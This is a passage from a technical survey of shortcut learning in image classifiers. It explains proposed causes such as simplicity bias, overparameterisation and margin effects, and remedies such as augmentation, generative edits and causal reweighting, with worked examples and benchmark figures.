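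Another of their experiments is better evidence. They trained six networks of different sizes on data that combined a linear feature, which predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, with 49 seven-slab features, each of which always predicted it correctly. The networks had test accuracies of 94% to 95%, which fell to 50% when the experimenters scrambled the linear feature. The same networks reached 100% when trained without the linear feature. The networks had relied on the simple feature even though it made them less accurate on their own training distribution.

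Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later gave a more general definition and proof of simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer. This bias can explain failures on photographs only if backgrounds are simpler than objects, as Shah and colleagues hypothesised. A classifier may be able to recognise grass from little more than colour and texture, while a cow's shape changes with its pose.

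Results on the Waterbirds dataset give some indirect support to the idea that the network learns the background first. Sagawa and colleagues found a worst-group accuracy of 6.7% after one pass through the training set and 60.0% after 300 passes. However, waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training set, so an early tendency to answer "landbird" would also lower accuracy on images of waterbirds on land.

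### Memorising the exceptions

A model is overparameterised when it has more capacity than it needs to fit every training example. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied how this affects rare groups. They trained models with a loss that gave each group the same total weight, a common remedy for shortcuts.

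On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit every training picture had one above 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, a small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit the training data had at least 42.4%.

One explanation is that models favour the rule that leaves them the least to memorise. A model with no training errors must memorise every picture its general rule gets wrong, which it can do using accidental details of that picture. In 1,000 of the pooled cow-and-camel pictures, the background rule gets 180 wrong and the shape rule gets 250 wrong, so a model that memorises as little as possible would rely on the background.

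This idea can be stated mathematically for linear models. The margin of an example is y(w · x), where w is the list of weights, x is the input and y is the label, +1 or −1. The margin is positive when the model gives the right label. When a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, approaches the max-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Memorising an example requires larger weights, so the max-margin classifier favours the rule with fewer exceptions. Counting rare groups more heavily in the loss doesn't change which classifier gradient descent approaches, so this remedy fails in large models.

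A large enough model can provably have a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a small one stays below one quarter. The proof requires the minority group to make up at most one example in 2,001, but experiments show the same pattern under milder conditions. With plain empirical risk minimisation, however, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size. Overparameterisation is therefore a better explanation of why a remedy stops working than of why shortcuts arise.

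### Geometric and statistical skews

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses tasks without the difficulties that the earlier explanations relied on. In these tasks, the core features predict the label perfectly with a straight boundary, and the background takes only two values and is sometimes misleading.

In the simplest such task, cows and camels each appear on both grass and sand, and each example has one number for the animal and one for the background. The max-margin classifier ignores the background, however strongly it correlates with the animal. Something else must therefore cause a classifier to rely on the background. Nagarajan and colleagues identify two possible causes, which they call geometric and statistical skews.

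A geometric skew arises because some examples are harder than others, and the majority group is more likely to contain the hardest ones because it has more examples. Suppose each picture has a core score, positive for cows and negative for camels, and a background value of +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The hardest cow on grass has a core score of 0.2, while every cow on sand scores at least 1. Likewise, the hardest camel on sand scores −0.2, while every camel on grass scores −1 or lower.

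A classifier that uses only the core score needs a weight of 5 to give the hardest cow a margin of 1. A weight of 1.67 on the core score and 0.67 on the background does the job more cheaply:

Hardest cow on grass: 1.67 × 0.2 + 0.67 = 1

Cow on sand with a core score of 1: 1.67 × 1 − 0.67 = 1

This pair of weights has a length ‖w‖ of about 1.8 instead of 5, so it is the max-margin solution. Suppose a new image shows a cow on sand, with a core score of 0.3. The output is 0.5 − 0.67 = −0.17, so the classifier labels the cow a camel, although the core score alone would have given the right answer.

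Their theorem bounds the background weight w_sp using r, the length of the weights needed to fit the minority from core features divided by the length needed to fit everyone:

1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1

In the example, r is 1/5, so the theorem puts w_sp between 0.11 and 4. As the minority shrinks, r approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1. The argument requires the weights to grow with the training set. They did so in experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, but the paper does not explain why, beyond suggesting that larger samples may contain harder examples. In one test, a ResNet was trained on small photographs with an added line whose colour depended on the class. Its accuracy fell by at least 10% when the relationship between colour and class changed.

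A statistical skew comes from stopping training after a finite time. Suppose the background matches the label with probability p and has size B. The first step of gradient descent changes the background weight in proportion to pB − (1 − p)B = (2p − 1)B, or 0.64B when p is 0.82. Later steps can undo this, but they shrink as the loss falls. The background's share of the output decays only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and more slowly for larger p. At that rate, the share after a million steps would still be about half the share after a thousand.

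One experiment isolated the effect of unequal frequencies by using two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a misleading feature. The matching copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the misleading ones ten to one. Duplicating examples doesn't change the distances between them, so it cannot create a geometric skew. Even so, networks trained on the ten-to-one set lost more accuracy when the spurious feature changed at test time than networks trained on the balanced set. This happened with both digits and small photographs.

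### The preference for large margins

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which for two classes equals log(1 + e^(−m)) on an example with margin m. The loss shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging margins even after the classifier labels every training example correctly. Puli and colleagues argue that this is enough to make a classifier rely on shortcuts, even without overparameterisation.

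One experiment trained a linear model on 1,000 synthetic examples, each made up of 300 numbers. One number was the label itself, a perfect core feature. Another was a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time and was ten times larger. The other 298 were random noise. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training data but less than 40% on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Test accuracy was about 90% on examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% on those where it didn't.

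Because the shortcut is ten times larger than the core feature, a weight of 0.1 on it produces the same margin as a weight of 1 on the core feature. This small weight is enough to classify nine tenths of the training examples correctly. The model then fits the exceptions using their noise, which doesn't help it classify new examples. Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the exceptions are few enough and the shortcut is large enough.

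The result depends on an assumption about the size of the shortcut, which was chosen to match reports that networks learn shortcuts first. The assumption may suit backgrounds, which often fill more of a picture than the object does, but the theorem cannot show that it holds for photographs.

A classifier that relies only on the core feature can give every example the same margin, while one that uses the shortcut has larger margins on examples where the shortcut predicts the correct label. Loss functions that discourage very large margins should therefore reduce reliance on shortcuts. In tests on Waterbirds, four such losses raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. On CelebA, they raised it from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%.

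These gains support the explanation, but much of the failure remains. The starting figures are well above the 60.0% and 41.1% reported in 2019. Tuning can account for much of such a difference, since Puli and colleagues found that adjusting the learning rate and the penalty on large weights could change ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points.

### Comparing the explanations

In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) tested several of these ideas together on artificial data from a known causal graph, in which one label variable, A, influenced another, B. They mixed ordinary data with interventional data, in which they set B independently of A, and checked whether networks used B's features to predict A.

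When both features were easy to learn, ordinary ERM did not rely on the shortcut until about 99% of the data came from the ordinary distribution. Stretching the clusters of examples to create a geometric skew lowered accuracy by less than 1%. These networks were much more robust than the max-margin theory would suggest, but the data had only two dimensions, so there was little noise the networks could use to memorise exceptions.

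The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger networks were more robust when the core feature was complex but perfectly predictive, but they relied more on the shortcut when the core feature was noisy, especially if interventional data were scarce. This fits the memorisation account, which also assumes noisy core features. It seems unlikely that one mechanism explains every shortcut, and Nagarajan and colleagues had concluded the same from their theory.

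### Backgrounds and camera traces in real photographs

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much classifiers rely on image backgrounds. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The table gives results for the least and most accurate of five networks they trained on these classes.

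| Test pictures | Least accurate network | Most accurate network |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.7% | 97.6% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 76.2% | 91.0% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 54.2% | 78.0% |
| Background only | 41.5% | 45.7% |

The difference between the second and third rows is a better measure of the background's role, because both rows contain pasted objects. Comparing the first row with the third would exaggerate that role, because cutting and pasting also damages the picture. The difference between the second and third rows is 22 points for the least accurate network and 13 for the most accurate. For networks trained on the whole of ImageNet, it ranges from 6 to 14 points.

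From the background alone, a classifier could reach over 40% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found a background that made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. More accurate networks were better at using backgrounds but also less easily misled by them. Adding training data from the same classes raised accuracy without noticeably shrinking the accuracy gap between matching and random backgrounds. This is what we would expect from the odds argument if the new pictures have the same correlation between background and class as the old ones.

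Newer models trained to match pictures with captions still have this weakness. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP and SigLIP 2 on Waterbirds without training them on it. The models' average accuracies were 74.5% and 72.4%, but both were about 51% accurate on their worst group. The models turn each picture into a list of numbers. For a composite picture, this list was close to the sum of the lists for the object and the background, so any classifier built on these lists could still use information about the background.

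Some shortcuts rely on almost invisible traces that cameras and file compression leave in pixels. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied these traces in *Invisible Shortcuts*. They examined about 40 million captioned web images with recorded camera settings. Pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and other topics differed in aperture or exposure time. When they trained networks on subsets with stronger links between topic and camera settings, those settings interfered more with the networks' ability to recognise what the pictures showed.

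Photographers probably use long lenses for football pictures because the players are far away. The subject would then influence the camera settings, with no need for a hidden common cause. A causal graph would show this as an arrow from the label to the nuisance feature. Assigning lenses at random would still remove the association.

To test cause and effect directly, Stojnić and colleagues assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings and varied how often its images received that setting instead of a random one. As the link between class and setting became stronger, a simple classifier could predict the compression setting more accurately from the network's features. It also became better at predicting other traces, including resizing and camera make, that had not been artificially linked to class.

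### Why a held-out test set misses the problem

A held-out test set usually comes from the same environment as the training pictures, so the spurious correlation still holds in it. An engineer who used such a test set to choose between the two cow-and-camel rules would pick the background rule (82% accuracy) over the shape detector (75%). A larger test set from the same environment would make this wrong choice more certain.

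When the core features predict the label perfectly, a rule based on them scores higher on a held-out test than a shortcut does, but the difference can be tiny. About 5% of birds in the Waterbirds training set have a mismatched background, and the reported average accuracy of 97.3% weights the groups in those proportions. Mismatched birds could account for all of the 2.7% error, which would put accuracy on them at 46%, or for none of it. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the data, so accuracy on that group could be anywhere from 0% to 100% with the same average.

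Breaking down the Waterbirds test results by background would reveal the problem, but only if someone suspects the background and labels it, and the test set contains some mismatched examples. Such labels also matter for choosing a model. When Puli and colleagues tuned ERM on CelebA without them, using accuracy averaged over the two hair colours, worst-group accuracy was 57.5% instead of 72.8%.

A classifier's shortcut can be something few people would think to label, such as an image's compression settings. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on images whose compression settings were linked to their class, then tested them on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on copies with the same link. As they strengthened the link, accuracy on the copies rose. Accuracy on the ordinary pictures did not change noticeably when the link was weak, but it fell when the link was strong.

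## Intervening by changing the images

In the cow-and-camel example, assigning backgrounds by coin flip removed the link between grass and cows, but doing this in the field would mean moving the animals. It is much easier to edit the pictures afterwards, by shifting their colours, pasting the animal onto another background or having an image generator redraw the scene. The label stays the same. Whether such an edit has the same effect as an intervention depends on what it changes.

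### When an edit imitates an intervention

Data augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of pictures. Engineers have long used it to make a small collection go further. Ilse and colleagues give a condition under which it also imitates a random intervention on the nuisance features. Write f for the process that turns nuisance features h_d and core features h_y into a picture. An edit, written aug, satisfies the condition if

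aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y)

A researcher can take a photograph and then edit it, or change the nuisance features at random in the field and then take the photograph. If both procedures produce the same picture, training on edited pictures is as good as training on pictures from the real intervention.

A change of hue is the simplest case. Hue is a position on the colour circle, so an edit can turn every hue in a picture by the same random angle g, which might make a green pasture purple. The condition then holds if turning the picture amounts to turning its features and the turn leaves the core features alone:

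g · f(h_d, h_y) = f(g · h_d, g · h_y) = f(g · h_d, h_y)

The second equality holds if the animal's shape is enough to identify its species. It fails if coat colour distinguishes two species, because the edit recolours the animal along with the grass.

Rotation works the same way when the nuisance feature is the tilt of the picture. Ilse and colleagues treat handwritten digits as unaffected by rotation, which is nearly right, although an upside-down 6 looks much like a 9. On pictures of animals and people, they found that random rotations drastically reduced accuracy. Preserving the label is therefore not enough to satisfy the condition. A rotated horse is still a horse, but horses in photographs usually stand upright, and a classifier that can't use this loses a helpful cue.

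### Choosing an edit by what it hides

Ilse and colleagues also propose a method for choosing among ten common image edits, including changes to brightness, contrast, hue, rotation and scale. The method requires a record of which environment each image came from.

1. Split the pictures from the training environments into a training set and a validation set.
2. For each edit, train a classifier on edited pictures to predict the environment, and measure its accuracy on the validation set.
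3. Select the edit with the lowest accuracy, averaged over five runs, along with any others within its standard error.

An edit that hides the environment presumably weakens the arrow from d to h_d. The researchers then trained ordinary classifiers with the selected edits and tested them in environments absent from the training data.

| Pictures | ERM | Best competing method | Selected edits | All edits at once |
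|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 85.7% | 88.3% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Coloured digits | 17.1% | 68.7% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| PACS | 67.1% | 73.4% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

The rotated digits came from four environments that differed only in the angle of rotation, and the procedure selected rotation. In the coloured digits, colour matched the label in 80% and 90% of the pictures from the two training environments but in only 10% of the test pictures. The experimenters had also made a quarter of the labels wrong at random, so a rule based on shape could reach at most about 75% accuracy. The procedure selected hue and translation, and its accuracy came close to that maximum.

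Both tests favour the procedure, since the candidate edits included the one that undid the difference between environments. PACS, which consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, is a harder test because no candidate edit turns a photograph into a sketch. The procedure selected four colour edits. Most of the improvement came on the sketches, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 72.2%, probably because a classifier that relies on colour does poorly on black-and-white drawings.

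The procedure measures how much information about the environment an edit destroys, but not how much information about the label is lost as well. An edit that turned every picture black would therefore rank first. Each of the ten candidate edits is mild, but using all of them at once gave lower accuracy than plain ERM on two of the three datasets.

Ilse and colleagues accept that in practice nobody can check whether an edit reaches every nuisance feature or spares every core feature, but they argue that an imperfect edit can still help. On synthetic data with five nuisance numbers and five core numbers, adding noise to at least three of the nuisance numbers gave a lower test error than ERM, even when some core numbers received noise too.

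### Steering an image generator

Changing an image's colours cannot replace a pasture with a beach. In *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, Mao and colleagues used BigGAN, an image generator that produces a picture from a class name and a list of random numbers. Simply sampling from it does not help, because the generator has learned to reproduce the combinations of pictures and labels in ImageNet. If ladles in ImageNet usually appear in someone's hand, they usually will in the generated pictures too.

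Mao and colleagues build on an earlier finding that certain directions in an image generator's internal features correspond to changes in viewpoint or background, and that the same direction has the same effect on every class. They generate a picture, move its internal features a random distance along these directions, and have the generator redraw it. They sample the distance from the same range for every class, so it does not depend on the label. In a variant, they also use style transfer to apply the new appearance to real photographs.

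This method adds a random step to the nuisance features instead of setting them, so it is still not quite an intervention in Pearl's sense. A random turn of the colour circle makes the final hue independent of the original one, but the result of a limited step along a line still depends on the starting point. An image of a ladle in a hand may well still show a hand after the change. The method should therefore weaken the inherited bias without removing all of it. Mao and colleagues checked this with the estimated nuisance factors that had predicted ImageNet labels better than chance. Steering reduced the correlation between these factors and the labels more than any of the four other augmentation methods they compared.

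The classifiers were tested on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs taken to break the usual links between objects and their backgrounds, settings and viewpoints.

| Training data | ResNet-18 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with random crops and flips | 20.5% | 30.0% |
| The same, with rotation and colour changes | 24.4% | 37.4% |
| The same, with ordinary generated pictures as well | 23.7% | 36.4% |
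| The same, with steered pictures and style transfer instead | 27.0% | 39.4% |

Mao and colleagues report a gain of over 9 points for ResNet-152, from 30.0% to 39.4%. But rotation and colour changes account for more than 7 of those points, leaving about 2 for the steering. Some of those 2 points may come from longer training, since they gave the larger networks that used generated pictures 40 extra passes through the data. Steering added 2.6 points for the smaller networks, which all trained for the same time.

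The ordinary generated pictures slightly lowered accuracy. Poor image quality can't be the whole reason, because the steered pictures came from the same generator and raised accuracy.

### A bound that hardly narrows anything

Because steering reaches only some nuisance features, it does not make P(y | do(x)) identifiable. Mao and colleagues instead use a bound from Pearl:

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

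In a share P(x) of cases, the picture would have been x without any intervention, so the data show how often the label was y. In the other cases, the label x would have received is unknown. It could have been y every time or never, so the probability of y when the picture is set to x is known only to within an interval of width 1 − P(x).

The interval is informative for a treatment that half of all patients receive, but not for a picture. If a million pictures are equally likely, P(x) is 0.000001 and the interval covers 99.9999% of the range from 0 to 1. A picture of a cow then has nearly the same bounds for "cow" as for "camel".

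Mao and colleagues prove that an intervention z with a higher P(x | z) gives a tighter bound, but the choice of z makes almost no difference when every P(x | z) is tiny. At their best setting, they report a log P(x | z) of −5.162. Even if this were the natural logarithm of a single image's probability, the bound would still be an interval 0.994 wide.

They also found that accuracy rose as the bound tightened, but there is a simpler explanation for this. They estimated P(x | z) from how well the generated pictures covered held-out ImageNet photographs, and pictures that resemble ImageNet should train a better ImageNet classifier whether or not they break any spurious correlation. The bound is useful as a rule for tuning the generator, but the evidence for the method itself comes from the ObjectNet results.

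### Assembling pictures from separate parts

Steering gives little control over what changes. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, divided the generator into three networks, one each for the object's shape, its texture and the background. A fixed formula combines their outputs at every pixel:

picture = m · t + (1 − m) · b

Here m is a mask that is close to 1 inside the object and 0 outside it, t is the texture and b is the background. Each network can receive a different class, so together they can draw an ostrich shape with the texture of a strawberry in a diving scene. With 1,000 classes, there are a billion combinations.

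The three networks start as copies of BigGAN, and each is trained for a different task. The shape network must produce a mask that is nearly all zeros and ones and outlines the most conspicuous object. The texture network must match small patches cut from the object, which preserve its surface but not its outline. The background network is penalised for anything conspicuous, so the object gradually shrinks and disappears.

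Sauer and Geiger then train a classifier with a separate output for each part, using equal numbers of real and generated ImageNet pictures. They report higher accuracy outside the training distribution and slightly lower accuracy within it.

This partly solves the problem of inherited bias. As they point out, a standard generative model trained only on red zeros cannot draw a green one. Dividing the generator into parts makes new combinations possible, but only because Sauer and Geiger assumed in advance what the parts were. In *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) object that other problems may involve more factors, or unknown ones. They add that breaking one particular link does not require modelling every factor.

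Reddy and colleagues also explain why some popular image edits don't remove confounding. CutMix, for example, builds a picture from patches of other pictures. Each patch keeps the original pairing of shape and colour, so the association between them remains.

They measure confounding between two features by how much conditioning on one differs from setting it. In their graph, this equals twice the mutual information between the features, which is zero when they are independent. The measure is 0.64 bits for animal and background in the pooled cow-and-camel pictures. Assigning every background by coin flip lowers it to 0, and doing so for only half the pictures lowers it to 0.15 bits.

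Randomising the backgrounds of half the pictures is enough to change which rule is best. Grass then gives odds of only 1.9 to 1 in favour of a cow, compared with 3 to 1 for the shape detector, so the most accurate classifier follows the shape when the two disagree. The switch happens once about 22% of the pictures have random backgrounds. The background still affects the classifier's confidence, however, and a weaker shape detector would require more edited pictures.

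### Surroundings worth keeping

The methods described so far aim to make the surroundings uninformative. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) argue that this can throw away useful information. Wild African elephants live in Kenyan savanna and not in Guatemalan forest, and this will still be true at new camera locations. When an animal is blurred or half hidden, its habitat may be the best clue. The number of trees behind it, however, only indicates which camera took the picture.

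Their edits therefore randomise the accidental features of an environment and preserve the informative ones. For iWildCam, a camera-trap dataset with 243 training cameras, they cut out each animal and paste it onto a background from another training camera that has recorded the same species. Camelyon17 is a set of tissue slides that classifiers must sort into tumour and non-tumour. Hospitals stain their slides differently, and only three hospitals supply training data, so the edits vary the colours of the two dyes and leave the cells' shapes unchanged.

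These edits raised the best out-of-domain score on iWildCam from 33.3% to 36.5%, and on Camelyon17 from 75.3% to 90.5%. A similar edit to birdsong recordings raised the best score from 31.8% to 37.8%. The environments in all three datasets are real cameras, hospitals and microphones, so these results are stronger evidence than those on coloured digits.

In Gao and colleagues' theory, spurious correlations can arise without a hidden confounder. When the training images come from only a few cameras, some accidental detail, such as a fallen log, is bound to coincide with a species that lives nearby. More pictures from the same cameras will not remove the correlation. For a linear model, they prove that ordinary training generalises poorly when there are fewer training environments than environment-dependent features. Randomising the accidental features reduces the number of environment-dependent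 features, so the model needs fewer training environments.

The drawback is that the classifier still relies on habitat. It may fail on a cow on a beach if none of the cameras that recorded cows faced a beach. That risk is reasonable for wild animals, which choose their habitat, but less so for livestock, which people move. Which associations will last can't be determined from the images alone, so someone has to know this from another source.

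In *Causally Guided Gaussian Perturbations for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Medical Imaging*, Pei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to use less outside knowledge. They trained a second network to mark the regions of a slide that matter for the diagnosis, and replaced the rest with random noise. When they added this to four existing training methods on Camelyon17, out-of-domain accuracy rose from 75.1–80.4% to 80.7–81.9%.

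This is well below the 90.5% that Gao and colleagues obtained by varying the dyes, although the experiments differ in other ways. One likely reason is that the dye colours the tumour cells as well as the surrounding tissue, so noise in the background leaves much of the nuisance feature unchanged.

### Known symmetries under hidden confounding

Ilse and colleagues worked with a graph in which the image has no effect on the label. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, studied the opposite case, in which X affects Y and a hidden confounder C affects both:

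Y = f(X) + ε(C) + noise

Suppose we know a symmetry of f, meaning an edit g for which f(gX) = f(X). Since X influences Y only through f, Y would have been the same if gX had occurred instead of X. Editing the recorded X therefore yields the same distribution as changing the mechanism that generates it. Akbar and colleagues call this a soft intervention because it changes how X arises without necessarily removing the influence of C.

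A small linear example shows when it helps. Let X₁ have a true effect of 1 on Y, and let X₂ and X₃ have none. The hidden C contributes to both X₂ and Y:

X₂ = C + N, Y = X₁ + C

Suppose C and N have variance 1, and all these variables except Y are independent, apart from the link between C and X₂. Ordinary regression then gives X₂ a weight of 1/2 instead of 0. X₂ has no effect on Y, so adding random noise of variance v to X₂ is a symmetry. This noise lowers the weight to 1/(2 + v), which is 1/4 for v = 2 and 1/10 for v = 8. Adding noise to X₃ is also a symmetry, but it leaves the weight of X₂ at 1/2.

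Akbar and colleagues prove the general version for linear Gaussian models with unlimited data. Training with such an edit estimates f at least as well as ERM does, and better exactly when the edit moves X along its spurious features. They also tested the idea on a physical device in which a webcam filmed tiny pictures on a screen and a sensor measured the light. A hidden variable controlled two lamps, one affecting the webcam and the other the sensor. Adding noise to the pictures brought the estimate closer to the true relation.

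They advise using such edits generously, since the worst outcome is no improvement. Ilse and colleagues' experience with applying all their edits at once is a reason for caution. It does not contradict the theorem, which assumes an exact symmetry. But if someone wrongly assumes that rotation is harmless for pictures of animals, the theorem does not apply and the classifier will get worse.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

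Most of these experiments involve one known nuisance feature. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a background next to another object, and the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training set, the background and the object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time. They do so independently, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of pictures.

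They measured how far accuracy on each kind of unusual picture fell below accuracy on the training distribution. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Training method | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Extra weight on errors in groups defined by background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

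CutMix reduced reliance on the object but tripled the loss from an unusual background. Protecting the groups with unusual backgrounds reduced that loss but increased reliance on the object. On ImageNet, altering the texture of images made networks less dependent on texture but more dependent on watermarks.

Alavi (2026) explains this in *Peel, Don't Whack* with a linear model in which the clues act like votes. We can reproduce the argument with odds. Suppose a car's body indicates its type correctly 85% of the time, the background 95% and the object 90%, and that their errors are independent. The table gives the odds in favour of the right answer when the body is a reliable guide.

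| Picture | Original training data | Random backgrounds | Random backgrounds and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual background only | 2.7 to 1 | 51 to 1 | 5.7 to 1 |
| Unusual object only | 12 to 1 | 1 to 1.6 | 5.7 to 1 |
| Both unusual | 1 to 30 | 1 to 1.6 | 5.7 to 1 |

A classifier trained on the original data correctly classifies pictures with a usual background and an unusual object, because the background outweighs the object. Randomising the backgrounds in training removes this support, so the classifier gets these pictures wrong, but it does less badly on pictures with two misleading clues. In Alavi's model, accuracy on the worst group never falls as edits cover more shortcuts, but accuracy on other groups can fall.

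The prediction held for real photographs. Alavi added a watermark as a second shortcut to a version of Waterbirds. Randomising the background alone lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both the background and the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. So an edit that strengthens another shortcut can still be worth making, if someone checks accuracy in every group. *MiMu* (2025) also found that shortcuts compete. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, a model trained with both background and watermark shortcuts performed better than one trained with the background shortcut alone and worse than one trained with the watermark shortcut alone.

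Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of edit. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a test picture contains and weights the layers accordingly. The method greatly reduced reliance on both shortcuts in UrbanCars, but it requires a list of the shortcuts in advance.

Li and colleagues' own discovery shows how incomplete such a list can be. Many training pictures of cartons in ImageNet carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often a factory's name. When they put a similar watermark on every validation picture, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and many of its answers became "carton". Every model they tested lost accuracy, including CLIP, whose training pictures of cartons also contained watermarks. Adding random watermarks during training removed most of the loss, but researchers had used ImageNet for years before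 anyone thought to try this.

### Letting models find and make the edits

Training data alone cannot show which associations are spurious, so an automatic search for shortcuts needs information from elsewhere. Alavi gets this information from large pretrained models.

The procedure compares pictures that a classifier gets wrong or is unsure about with pictures it classifies correctly and confidently. A vision-language model describes both sets, and a language model turns the differences into guesses about the surroundings, such as a type of background. Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures by gradually removing noise, then redraws the relevant region, and another model checks that the object is still there. The procedure keeps an edit if it changes the classifier's output more than a placebo edit does, and retrains the classifier on the edited pictures.

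The table shows worst-group accuracy with these generated edits and with exact edits, which swap the components the experimenters used to assemble the pictures. Exact edits do not exist for the last three datasets.

| Dataset | ERM | Diffusion edits | Exact edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds with watermarks | 66.5% | 78.9% | 98.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% |
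| Spawrious, one background per class | 55.1% | 73.2% | |
| Spawrious, several backgrounds per class | 34.1% | 46.5% | |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 42.8% | |

Diffusion edits helped on five of the six datasets, but fell far short of exact edits on the three where both were available. The search usually identified the right shortcut, so most of the shortfall comes from the editing. On those three datasets, the diffusion edits damaged the object in at most 0.3% of cases. Their main fault was changing too little. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background from one type to the other.

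Damage to the object is rarer but more dangerous, because the edited picture then keeps a label that no longer fits. Suppose that the core feature is right with probability p and that a share δ of the edits reverses it. In the edited data, it is right with probability

p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ

If p is 0.95 and 5.6% of the edits are bad, it falls to 0.90. A remaining shortcut that is right 90% of the time then has as much influence as the core feature. If the edits cover every shortcut, no shortcut competes with the core feature, and in this model the tolerance for bad edits rises to 50%. Networks trained on real photographs tolerated fewer bad edits. When Alavi edited only the backgrounds and swapped the bird in 5% of the pictures, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

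Automatic checking can miss such damage. In one experiment, a network that learned to make its own edits painted over the objects, and CLIP, used as the checker, accepted 79% to 92% of the results. To address this, Alavi audits a random sample of the accepted edits and discards any type of edit that fails too often. In the Waterbirds test with watermarks, the audit caught the swapped birds every time.

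A strict audit can also discard the edit that a classifier needs. On CelebA, the search correctly identified gender as the shortcut, but the audit rejected the edit that changed gender in one run and left no edits in the other two.

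## Intervening without changing the images: reweighting, matching and adjustment

Training can break the link between surroundings and label by counting existing pictures differently, instead of editing them to produce new ones. If few pictures show cows on sand, training can give those pictures more weight until grass no longer predicts the animal. This avoids the risk that editing will damage an object or change too little of the scene. But it requires knowing which background each picture shows, or finding a substitute for that knowledge.

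### Balancing against a recorded background

Backdoor adjustment is the method that recovered the effect of Cheryl's bananas from records of her potassium. If a recorded variable V blocks every backdoor path from T to O, and is not itself an effect of T, then

P(o | do(t)) = Σ_v P(o | t, v) · P(v)

Suppose that the label causes the picture, as in the graph of Ilse and colleagues. The animal y then takes the place of T, and the picture x takes the place of O. The backdoor path is y ← c → d → h_d → x, through the country and the landscape. Holding the landscape fixed blocks it, even if nobody recorded the country:

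P(x | do(y)) = Σ_d P(x | y, d) · P(d)

These are the pictures we would get by choosing an animal and placing it in a randomly drawn landscape. Weighting the existing pictures gives the same distribution. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, use the weights

w(y, d) = P(y) · P(d) / P(y, d)

In the pooled cow-and-camel pictures, they work out as follows:

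| | Share of pictures | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 41% | 0.61 | 25% |
| Cow on sand | 9% | 2.78 | 25% |
| Camel on grass | 9% | 2.78 | 25% |
| Camel on sand | 41% | 0.61 | 25% |

The background now gives no help in identifying the animal. Half of the grassy pictures, by weight, show cows, and when the shape detector outputs "cow", the picture shows a cow with probability 0.75 on either background. These probabilities are the same as when backgrounds were assigned by coin flip.

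The cost is precision. Of 1,000 pictures, the 180 with unusual backgrounds now carry half the total weight, so their accidental details matter more. The effective sample size measures this loss:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The 1,000 weighted pictures here carry about as much information as 590 unweighted ones. The loss is greater in Waterbirds, where giving the four groups equal total weight makes each of the 56 waterbirds on land count 62 times as much as a landbird on land. The dataset's 4,795 pictures then carry about as much information as 650 unweighted ones.

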